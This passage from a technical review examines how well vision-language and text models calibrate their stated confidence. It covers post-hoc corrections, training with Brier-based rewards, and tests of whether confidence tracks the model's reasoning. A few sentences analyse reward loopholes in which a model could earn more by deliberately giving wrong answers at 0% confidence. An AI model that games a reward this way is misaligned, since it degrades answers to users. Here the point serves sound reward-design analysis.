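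A low ECE may be of little use for judging individual answers. On SLAKE's closed questions, Qwen3-VL 32B's 20 runs almost never disagreed, and Platt scaling lowered every score to about 80%, the model's accuracy. ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.000, but AUROC stayed at 0.500, which is chance level. A doctor could learn the model's average accuracy from these scores, but nothing about whether its answer on a particular scan was right.

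The same case suggests that the test was easier than real use. The uncorrected ECE was identical in all five folds, so each fold must have had the same share of right answers. Random folds of 71 questions would typically differ in accuracy by several percentage points. A correction works especially well when the model is exactly as accurate on new questions as on those used to fit the correction, but a hospital can't ensure this for future patients.

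When Byun and colleagues refitted their corrections on smaller sets, 100 to 200 labelled answers were usually enough, and 10 to 25 brought much of the benefit. That is plausible when the starting error is 40 points, since even a rough estimate of accuracy removes most of it. But 25 answers are too few to show whether the right confidence is 60% or 70%.

### Adding a sign of hallucination

Applying an increasing function to a model's confidence cannot rank a wrong answer below a right answer that had lower confidence. To improve the ranking, a correction needs information that the confidence doesn't contain.

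Byun and colleagues added a score for hallucination, meaning here an answer without support in the image. The model answers each question ten times with the original picture and ten times with a slightly altered one. The score, called VASE, compares the meanings of the two sets of answers and measures how widely they spread. A higher score makes a hallucination more likely. The correction then has two inputs, the confidence $c$ and the hallucination score $h$:

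$$s = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

This version uses the confidence itself instead of its log-odds. In all 160 fits, $a$ was positive or zero and $b$ was negative or zero, so signs of hallucination never raised the corrected confidence.

For Qwen3-VL 8B's stated confidence on open questions, the average fitted values were $a = 12.9$, $b = -0.79$ and $d = -11.3$. With these values, an answer at 90% gets a corrected confidence of 58% if its hallucination score is 0, but 38% if the score is 1. An answer at 85% with a score of 0 gets 42%, so it ranks above the 90% answer with a score of 1. Platt scaling on confidence alone cannot reorder answers in this way.

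For LLaVA-NeXT 7B on closed questions, $a$ was only 0.25, so the corrected confidence barely depends on the stated confidence. With a hallucination score of 0, the corrected confidence rises from 55% to 61% as the stated confidence goes from 0 to 100%.

Across all eight models, the hallucination score raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points, and by 7.3 points on open questions. The gains were largest for stated confidence on open questions, at 10.1 points. In that setting, InternVL3 2B's AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.731.

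Those gains require 20 extra answers per question, and agreement among those answers could itself serve as a confidence measure. For four of the eight models, agreement alone ranked answers to open questions better than stated confidence combined with the hallucination score. With InternVL3 2B, for example, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.782. A fairer test of the hallucination score is to add it to agreement, which improved the ranking for all eight models on open questions. The gain was about 11 points for the two larger Qwen3-VL models, whose answers rarely differed between samples, and 1 to 4 points for the other six.

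On closed questions the hallucination score helped much less, because it was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Byun and colleagues replaced it with the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and combined that with agreement between samples:

| Model | AUROC, agreement | With hallucination score | With yes/no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.551 | 0.639 | 0.789 |
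| InternVL3 8B | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.607 |

For Qwen3-VL 8B, one pass through the model gave more useful information than 20 additional answers. However, the signal from that pass had a higher ACE than the hallucination score did (0.149 compared with 0.101), so the best signal for ranking wasn't the best for calibration.

### Combining token and stated confidence

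Dang and colleagues also add information, but from signals that a single reply already provides. Their method combines token confidence, stated confidence and a measure of how closely the two agree about the chosen option. If its token confidence is $p$ and its stated confidence $s$, the agreement is

$$\kappa = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|p-s|^2}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly agreement falls as the figures move apart. With $\tau = 0.1$, two equal figures have an agreement of 1, while 70% and 44% have an agreement of 0.51. Two low figures can agree perfectly, so $\kappa$ says nothing by itself about whether an answer is likely to be right.

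The method takes the log-odds of token confidence, stated confidence and agreement. To these it adds the lead of the top option over the next one and a measure of how concentrated the option probabilities are. A weighted sum of the five numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_5$ gives the corrected confidence:

$$\hat q = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \phi_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The method is equivalent to Platt scaling when its only input is the log-odds of token confidence. Its weights can't be negative, so a stronger sign of reliability never lowers the result. This helps prevent the method from fitting odd patterns in small samples. But if a model states higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, the method can at most give stated confidence zero weight, because it can't treat a high value as a sign of error.

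A final step adds a constant $\delta$ inside $\sigma$ so that mean confidence equals accuracy. This shifts the confidence scores without changing the order in which they rank the answers.

For the five open models on six benchmarks, the combined score had a lower ECE than the better of the two original signals in 28 of 30 comparisons. The largest drop was for InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, from 0.419 to 0.024. The effect on ranking was mixed, with AUROC rising in about half of the comparisons and falling in most of the others. The changes ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for MiniCPM-V-2.6 on ConBench to a loss of 11.6 points for the same model on MMMU-Pro. Comparing against the better signal is a demanding test, since a user wouldn't know beforehand which one was better. The extra information makes a better ranking possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a fit with poorly chosen weights can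 rank answers worse than one of its inputs.

The ECE results would be less convincing if the accuracy in the final step came from the test questions, because the method would then be using the answers it was supposed to predict, and the gap would vanish automatically. Dang and colleagues' main procedure avoids this by fitting the weights on a calibration set and taking the accuracy from a separate validation set, without using the test set for either step.

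For small datasets, they recommend rotating the data through several folds and then setting $\delta$ from the accuracy on the whole collection. No answer is used to fit the weights that predict it, but if the same answers also serve as the test, they do influence $\delta$. The paper doesn't seem to specify which procedure produced the result on each benchmark. This matters because a three-way split would leave very little to test on in samples as small as 154 questions, the size that two models' ScienceQA scores suggest.

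### When the questions change

Every fitted correction rests on the assumption that a given confidence will go on meaning the same accuracy. A change in how often the model states 95% does no harm if answers at 95% are still right equally often. The trouble starts when the mix includes different kinds of question. For kinds $k$, the right corrected value at confidence $c$ is

$$P(\text{right} \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(\text{right} \mid c, k).$$

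Suppose that when a model states 95% confidence, it is right on 90% of questions about which organ a scan shows, but on only 50% of questions about abnormalities. If its answers at 95% are split evenly between the two kinds, a single correction will change 95% to 70%, which is 20 points too low for organs and 20 points too high for abnormalities. At a clinic where 80% of the answers at 95% are about abnormalities, the model will be right on 58% of them, so the corrected figure will be 12 points too high overall. Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question solves this, but each correction needs its own labelled answers.

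Byun and colleagues tested whether their two-input correction transfers by fitting it on one of their three datasets and applying it to the others. Which dataset they fitted it on made relatively little difference. A correction fitted on a different dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the dataset itself, which they attributed to overfitting.

That result is surprising because the ECE of Qwen3-VL 8B's stated confidence on open questions was 0.299 on SLAKE and 0.455 on VQA-Med-2019. If nearly all of that is overconfidence, subtracting the right amount for SLAKE would leave the model about 16 points too confident on VQA-Med-2019. Either the hallucination score makes up much of the difference by flagging more answers on the harder dataset, or "relatively little" still allows for errors of this size. Running the same test with plain Platt scaling would distinguish between these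 explanations.

All three datasets consist of radiology questions, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about larger changes, such as from everyday photographs to X-rays or from clear pictures to blurred ones. A correction based only on stated confidence will probably fail on blurred pictures, because stated confidence often hardly changes while accuracy falls sharply.

Dang and colleagues argue that new questions are often just harder or easier overall, and that the order of the answers remains informative. In that case, changing $\delta$ is enough, but finding its new value requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new questions, which takes more labels. If the model is right about half the time, 100 labelled answers give its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5.

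## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training changes a model's weights so that the confidence it states is better calibrated, whereas a fitted correction adjusts the confidence after the model has stated it. Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times, a reward function scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

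### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

Standard reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with 60% confidence earns the same reward as one stated with 100%, so training favours neither figure. Often the prompt asks for a confidence only when the model is tested.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on a text model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other datasets. The last row of the table shows RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), their own method:

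| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on right answers only, the ECE equals the error rate on both sets of tests, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Before training, its mean confidence was at most 93%. On HotpotQA, ECE fell only because the model made fewer mistakes. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose.

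Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) found a milder version of this in Qwen3-8B. Training that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.315, as accuracy rose by 5 points. On general questions, accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. *VL-Calibration* uses the same kind of training on images as a comparison but reports the results only in charts.

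### Why a Brier penalty works

The Brier score can serve as a penalty during training. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term on the right-hand side, which is smallest when $c = p$. If the model has a 60% chance of being correct but states 100%, its penalty is 0 when the answer is correct and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.40 on average. If it states 60%, the penalty is 0.16 when correct and 0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.24, the lowest possible average.

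Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time would average a penalty of 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.48 by stating 60%. Training would then push the model to state 100% whenever it was more likely right than wrong. A penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

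Used alone, the Brier penalty has a loophole. A model can give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. RLCR closes the loophole by keeping the reward for right answers. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

If the model states the true chance $p$ that its answer is right, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

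Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and for an honest answer at 60% confidence it averages 0.67, which exceeds the expected reward of 0.60 for being right. The model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that penalties with an upper limit avoid this problem if the reward for right answers is large enough relative to the penalty.

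RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence, but the reward improves calibration much more than the analysis does. When the trained model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model rewarded only for correct answers was asked to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Using a second model to judge answers can give nearly as good calibration as RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether another model of the same size had answered correctly. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, close to RLCR's. On the other tests, it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with RLCR's 0.68. It also requires running two large models.

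### Models that almost always say 90%

The proof shows which stated confidence earns the highest reward, but training may not find it, because reinforcement learning can only compare confidence levels that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three text models and found that fewer than 5% of the replies included a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

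RLCR uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only 2% of a model's replies give a low confidence, a group of eight has none 85% of the time. When all eight replies give 90%, comparing them can't show whether 50% would have been better.

Even when a rare figure does appear, it has little effect on average. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states figure $i$, $\eta_i$ the logit behind that probability, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all figures. The training signal for figure $i$ is

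$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The expected Brier penalty is 0.41 for a stated confidence of 90% and 0.25 for a stated confidence of 50%. If the model outputs 90% in 98% of its replies and 50% in the rest, the training signal toward 50% is about 0.003. If it output the two figures equally often, the signal would be 0.04, about 13 times as strong.

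Wang and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model stated only a few different confidence values throughout training. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. In their mathematics tests, AUROC rose from 0.719 for the untrained model to 0.824, so their report that it didn't improve during training overstates the problem.

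CalibSFT adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a new confidence figure halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right replies get 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across all replies is still 60%. The training set includes equal numbers of replies at each confidence level so that the model practises the whole range. The model learns to state confidence from all of these replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

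Applying CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. It also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. CalibSFT alone had an ECE of 0.142 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR alone. But it lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612, so it isn't a full substitute for reinforcement learning.

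These experiments used only text. Vision-language models also tend to state high figures whatever the question, so they probably face the same obstacle.

### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* adapts RLCR to images. A wrong answer may come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about a picture the model read correctly, and a single confidence figure doesn't distinguish the two. The model therefore describes the picture, reasons about it and answers, then gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for its visual description and one for its reasoning. Divided by 10, these become the visual confidence $v$ and the reasoning confidence $r$. Their harmonic mean is the overall confidence:

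$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. But the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9, while a model that reads 90% of pictures correctly and reasons correctly on 90% of those will get about 81% of answers right, ignoring lucky guesses. Multiplying the two scores would give 0.81. The paper compared the harmonic mean with the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the lower of the two scores, and the harmonic mean had the lowest ECE. The paper didn't test the product.

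The overall confidence can still be calibrated, because training rewards the model when $\Phi$ matches the outcome, and the model can learn to lower its scores. To reach 81% overall, it could state 90% for vision and 74% for reasoning. The reasoning score would then no longer be the chance that its reasoning is right.

Training the visual score is harder, since the dataset doesn't say whether the model's description of a picture is correct. *VL-Calibration* estimates this from the model's own probabilities. It hides 80% of the picture's patches at random and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the description change, using the average KL divergence $D$. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. It also measures the average entropy $H$ of those probabilities with the full picture, which is low when the model is sure of its words. Apart from a small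 constant that prevents division by zero, the visual signal is

$$S = \log\frac{D}{H}.$$

A description with $D = 0.8$ and $H = 0.2$ has a signal of 1.39, and one with $D = 0.2$ and $H = 0.4$ has a signal of −0.69. The method then compares each signal with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a target $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1. In a batch of only these two descriptions, the targets would be 0.73 and 0.27.

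One weakness of these targets is that they are relative, so they would average about 50% even in a batch where every description was right. A misreading can also score well because it too depends on the picture, as when a model confidently reads a blurred 3 as an 8. Still, the signal separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 image descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, better than the six alternatives compared.

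The full reward has three parts:

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4(v - \tilde S)^2$$

Doubling the Brier penalty removes RLCR's guarantee that a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately answering wrong. If the model's stated overall confidence matches its probability $p$ of being correct, the first two parts of the reward average $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 50%. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. The trained models show no sign of having learned to do this, since their average accuracy was higher than RLCR's.

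GRPO makes every token in a reply less likely if the reply scores below its group's average. As a final adjustment, *VL-Calibration* increases this penalty by up to 10% for the least certain words in the visual description and reduces it by up to 10% for the most certain ones.

### Results on thirteen benchmarks

The main experiments trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems. The thirteen test sets cover mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge, and one of them holds unused questions from ViRL-39K itself. These are the averages:

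| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

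For the smaller model, the best earlier method is RLCR, retrained on the same images. Compared with RLCR, ECE fell by 6.9 points, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and AUROC also improved. Higher accuracy therefore can't account for most of the drop in ECE. The improvement was similar for another model, InternVL3.5-4B, whose ECE fell from 0.209 with RLCR to 0.103.

Asking for two scores without adding the visual signal lowered RLCR's ECE only from 0.167 to 0.164. The visual signal lowered it to 0.121, and the adjustment to individual words lowered it further to 0.098. Using only the entropy half of the signal gave an ECE of 0.119, no worse than the full signal, but a lower AUROC (0.723 compared with 0.751). The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.005 for ECE across five test runs of the finished model, but not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

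The visual score seems to reflect mistakes in the description. On 1,000 replies that people checked, the untrained model's mean visual confidence was 91% for correct descriptions and 74% for incorrect ones. After training, the figures were 79% and 36%. These results don't show whether the overall confidence follows the model's reasoning, and some evidence suggests that calibration training can weaken that connection.

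Calibration improved much less on unfamiliar academic questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.026 on the unused ViRL-39K questions but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, where RLCR's was 0.340. A low average can therefore hide large calibration errors on a particular kind of question. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the paper highlights an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.112 for the best earlier method, but the untrained model's was already 0.022.

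### Checking the untrained baseline

The improvement from 0.421 is less certain than the improvement over RLCR, because some of the untrained model's results are inconsistent. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-4B has an accuracy of 0.514 and an ECE of 0.773. Even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 0.486.

With the reported accuracy and an AUROC of 0.504, no set of confidence figures can produce an ECE above about 0.76, so the reported ECE, accuracy and AUROC can't all describe the same set of answers. For ECE to go higher, the model would also have to be very underconfident in its right answers. Its confidence would then tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which would put AUROC below 0.5.

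The appendix doesn't explain the conflict, but one possible cause is missing confidence values. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the appendix counts 3,087 confidence values for the untrained model and 3,665 for RLCR, so the untrained model probably often failed to state one. If the evaluation treated missing values as 0%, each right answer without a stated confidence would have added a large error. This could explain why the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.332 despite getting 91% of a set of counting questions right. If 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones were scored as 0% confidence and the rest as 100%, the ECE would be about 0.336.

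Missing figures can't explain Geo3K's ECE so easily, because the ECE couldn't exceed 0.514 if they were spread evenly over right and wrong answers. A mismatch between the accuracy and ECE calculations seems more likely. For instance, the ECE calculation may have marked right answers wrong because they weren't in the requested format. If overconfidence accounts for the whole ECE, the accuracy used to compute it must have been below 23%. The table also lists the same Geo3K accuracy, 0.514, for both model sizes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

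In all, two of the smaller model's thirteen untrained results and six of the larger model's have an ECE higher than overconfidence alone could produce. Excluding the smaller model's two leaves it with an average ECE of 0.371 without training, 0.173 with RLCR and 0.107 with VL-Calibration. Training still lowers ECE, though the same faults may have affected the other untrained results less visibly. If formatting was a problem, learning the required format may also explain some of the 21-point rise in accuracy.

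### Learning from damaged pictures

Other methods alter pictures to teach a model when to be less confident. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add noise to the object that a question is about and set the confidence label by the amount of noise. The label falls from 100% for an untouched object to 50% at half the maximum noise and 0% at the maximum. They fine-tune the model to state these labels and then train it to prefer each label to its opposite, for example 70% to 30%.

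The labels measure damage to the image rather than the chance of a correct answer. A model may easily recognise a car through moderate noise, in which case a label of 50% is too low. The second stage can't correct this because it never compares 70% with 95%, and for a label of 50% the preferred and rejected figures are identical.

The main measure of success is also flawed, because it tests accuracy rather than calibration. For each question, the model rates its confidence in every candidate answer, and Zhao and colleagues count how often the highest-rated answer is correct. A model that always gave the right option 51% and the wrong one 49% would get a perfect score despite being badly underconfident. On one set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 0.11 to 0.71, but its ECE fell only from 0.412 to 0.405.

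The ECE figures are also hard to interpret. When 71% of answers are right, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.29 to ECE, so either the trained model was very underconfident on some answers or accuracy and ECE were computed with different definitions of a right answer. Calibration improved more clearly for two other models on the same questions, with ECE falling from 0.570 to 0.423 for Qwen-VL and from 0.180 to 0.095 for Phi-3.5-Vision. It barely changed for InternVL2, which started at 0.070.

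In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du and colleagues use noise in a reward instead of a label. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clean picture and a copy with noise in the important regions. The method trains token confidence, not a percentage that the model writes. If $C$ is the token confidence averaged over the reply to the clean picture and $C'$ the same for the noisy one, the confidence part of the reward is

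$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta(C - C')\big) + (2y-1)\,C_{\text{norm}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the clean-picture confidence after rescaling. Since a larger $C$ means more confidence, the first term rewards the model for being more confident with the clean picture.

The first term rewards a drop in confidence even if the model still answers correctly from the noisy picture. The second isn't a proper scoring rule, because it rises linearly with confidence when the answer is right and falls linearly when it is wrong. Its average is $(2p-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. If $C_{\text{norm}}$ runs from 0 to 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.20 at full confidence but only 0.12 at a confidence of 0.6. This term therefore pushes confidence to the maximum when an answer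 is more likely right than wrong, and to the minimum when it is more likely wrong.

The results on MathVision fit this analysis. The drop in confidence caused by noise grew from 0.32 to 1.39 on the method's own scale. But ECE on clean pictures fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and the rise in accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4% is enough to explain that change. The model became slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.548 to 0.594, but it remained extremely overconfident.

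### Measuring what the picture contributes

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, measure how much an altered picture should lower a model's confidence instead of guessing. They show the model each medical question in four versions, pairing the real picture or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. The model answers each version ten times, and its success rate on that version becomes the target for its confidence. If it answers a question correctly nine times out of ten with the real picture and three times out of ten with a black one, the targets are 90% and 30%.

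They don't use reinforcement learning. Their loss function acts directly on the probabilities of the possible confidence figures, which avoids waiting for a rare figure to appear in a sampled reply. The loss has four parts:

- a Brier penalty for the distance between the stated confidence and $a$
- an "anchor" that penalises distance from 50%, to stop the model from stating only extreme figures
- a penalty when confidence changes between versions by more or less than the success rate does
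- a penalty for changing the model's answers

The anchor spoils the Brier penalty's main property. If the Brier part has weight $\lambda$ and the anchor $1-\lambda$, their sum is lowest at

$$c = \lambda a + (1-\lambda) \times 0.5.$$

For MedGemma-4B, the tuning procedure chose $\lambda = 0.2$. These two parts alone would make the model state 60% on questions it always gets right and 40% on questions it never gets right. The third part of the loss pulls the figures further apart. These are MedGemma's results before and after training on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA:

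| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, the trained model ranked its answers very well, but its ECE got worse. Its mean confidence was 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. This averages to about 64%, well below its accuracy of 80.5%. Most of the calibration error is therefore underconfidence, which a strong pull towards 50% would produce. Platt scaling could probably correct much of it without harming the ranking.

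The large drops in ECE on the other two test sets are less impressive than they look. A model that stated 50% for every question would have an ECE of 0.037 on PMC-VQA, lower than the trained model's, and a Brier score of 0.25 on any test set. The trained model's Brier score is only slightly better than 0.25 on PMC-VQA and slightly worse on MedXpertQA, the hardest set. Its AUROC on MedXpertQA is close to chance, so a doctor couldn't use its confidence to find the wrong answers on that set.

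The third part of the loss, which compares the versions, accounts for much of the improved ranking. Without it, AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.736 instead of 0.926. The fourth part preserves accuracy, which fell to 31.3% on PMC-VQA when Senoglu and colleagues removed that part. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) addresses the risk of losing accuracy differently, in medical models trained with GRPO. Its method estimates confidence before and after the answer, rescales each estimate with its own temperature and averages their log-odds. The answering model stays fixed while the temperatures are fitted, so this step can't make its answers worse.

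## Whether stated confidence depends on what the model saw and reasoned

A model can be well calibrated without checking any of its answers. Suppose it has learned that it gets 90% of questions about bar charts right and 50% of geometry problems. If it states 90% for every chart and 50% for every geometry problem, its ECE is 0, even though a flawed proof gets the same confidence as a sound one.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate the two probabilities involved. For a prompt $x$, a piece of written reasoning $z$ and an answer $a$, they are

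$$p_{\text{question}} = P(\text{right} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(\text{right} \mid x, z, a).$$

The first, $p_{\text{question}}$, is the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second is the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that states either one is calibrated. A model that states only $p_{\text{question}}$ can also have a good AUROC, because answers to easy questions are right more often. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with *VL-Calibration* has an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.84 within single benchmarks, so its confidence varies within each benchmark, but it could still depend only on the question and not on the model's answer.

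In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues tested this by altering what the model had written. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, before and after VL-Calibration, which trains separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning. Each model describes the picture, reasons, answers and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. They recorded the probability the model gave each of the eleven possible scores, so they could detect changes too small to alter the written score.

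### Swapping the description, reasoning or answer

In the first experiment, they replaced one part of the reply and kept the rest. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote five alternative versions of each part. For every pair of versions, Yang and colleagues compared the two resulting distributions over the scores, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P+Q)$$

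It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the share of comparisons with a divergence of at most 0.1, which Yang and colleagues count as almost no change, over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

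They conclude that confidence is largely independent of the reply and that calibration training made this worse. But the swaps are weaker evidence than they look. The new descriptions were supposed to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer, and the new reasoning also had to keep the answer. Replacing one accurate description with another shouldn't change confidence much. If all five candidate answers are different, at most one is right, so at least six of the ten pairs consist of two wrong answers. A model that gave every wrong answer the same low score would also show no change on those pairs.

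The divergence also treats the scores as unordered labels. If a model's probabilities change from 90% for a score of 9 and 10% for a score of 4 to 60% and 40%, its average confidence falls by 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.09. For the trained models, Yang and colleagues averaged the divergences of the visual and reasoning scores. A new description that produced a divergence of 0.18 in the visual score and none in the reasoning score would therefore count as almost no change. That could explain part of the rise from 40% to over 80%. The rise was smaller at 8 billion parameters, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

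The idea of swapping answers comes from work on text. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 different answers to the same question and found that the models' stated confidence usually barely changed. They then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to state different confidence for each. Gemma's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.210 to 0.056, and its AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.659. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a method that only rewards a good Brier score did about as well as ADVICE on ECE (0.057 compared with ADVICE's 0.062) and better on AUROC.

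Kumaran and colleagues found that the answer had a much stronger effect on stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the internal representation of a high-confidence answer's words with an average from other questions, stated confidence dropped to the lowest category. Erasing an answer is a cruder change than substituting a plausible one, so both results can hold. Stated confidence may require an answer to be present but depend little on its details.

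### Masking the reasoning

In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues hid parts of the model's own description and reasoning. The words stayed in place, but the model could not use them when processing what came after. The image, question and answer remained visible. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose from 0 to 75%, then went back up when they hid all of the description and reasoning.

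Yang and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models barely use their reasoning. But hiding three quarters of the text lowered the models' confidence, which couldn't have happened if they didn't use it at all. Partial masking leaves random fragments, which may look like bad reasoning. Full masking leaves a question with a bare answer, which resembles the short replies in ordinary training data. That input is still strange, since no training example has a long stretch of hidden text before the answer, and the model's confidence on it may reveal little about how it normally arrives at a confidence figure.

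### Before and after "wait"

In the third experiment, Yang and colleagues searched the models' replies for expressions of doubt such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". They found at least one in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's replies and in 57.2% of those from the VL-Calibration version. They made two shortened copies of each of these replies, one ending just before the phrase and the other after the sentence that followed it. They then added the model's final answer to both copies and compared the confidence.

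Confidence moved by 2 points or less in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for the trained version, and it did not consistently fall in either. By this measure the trained model responded more to its own doubts, which is the opposite of the swapping result. However, the trained model's figures come only from its reasoning score.

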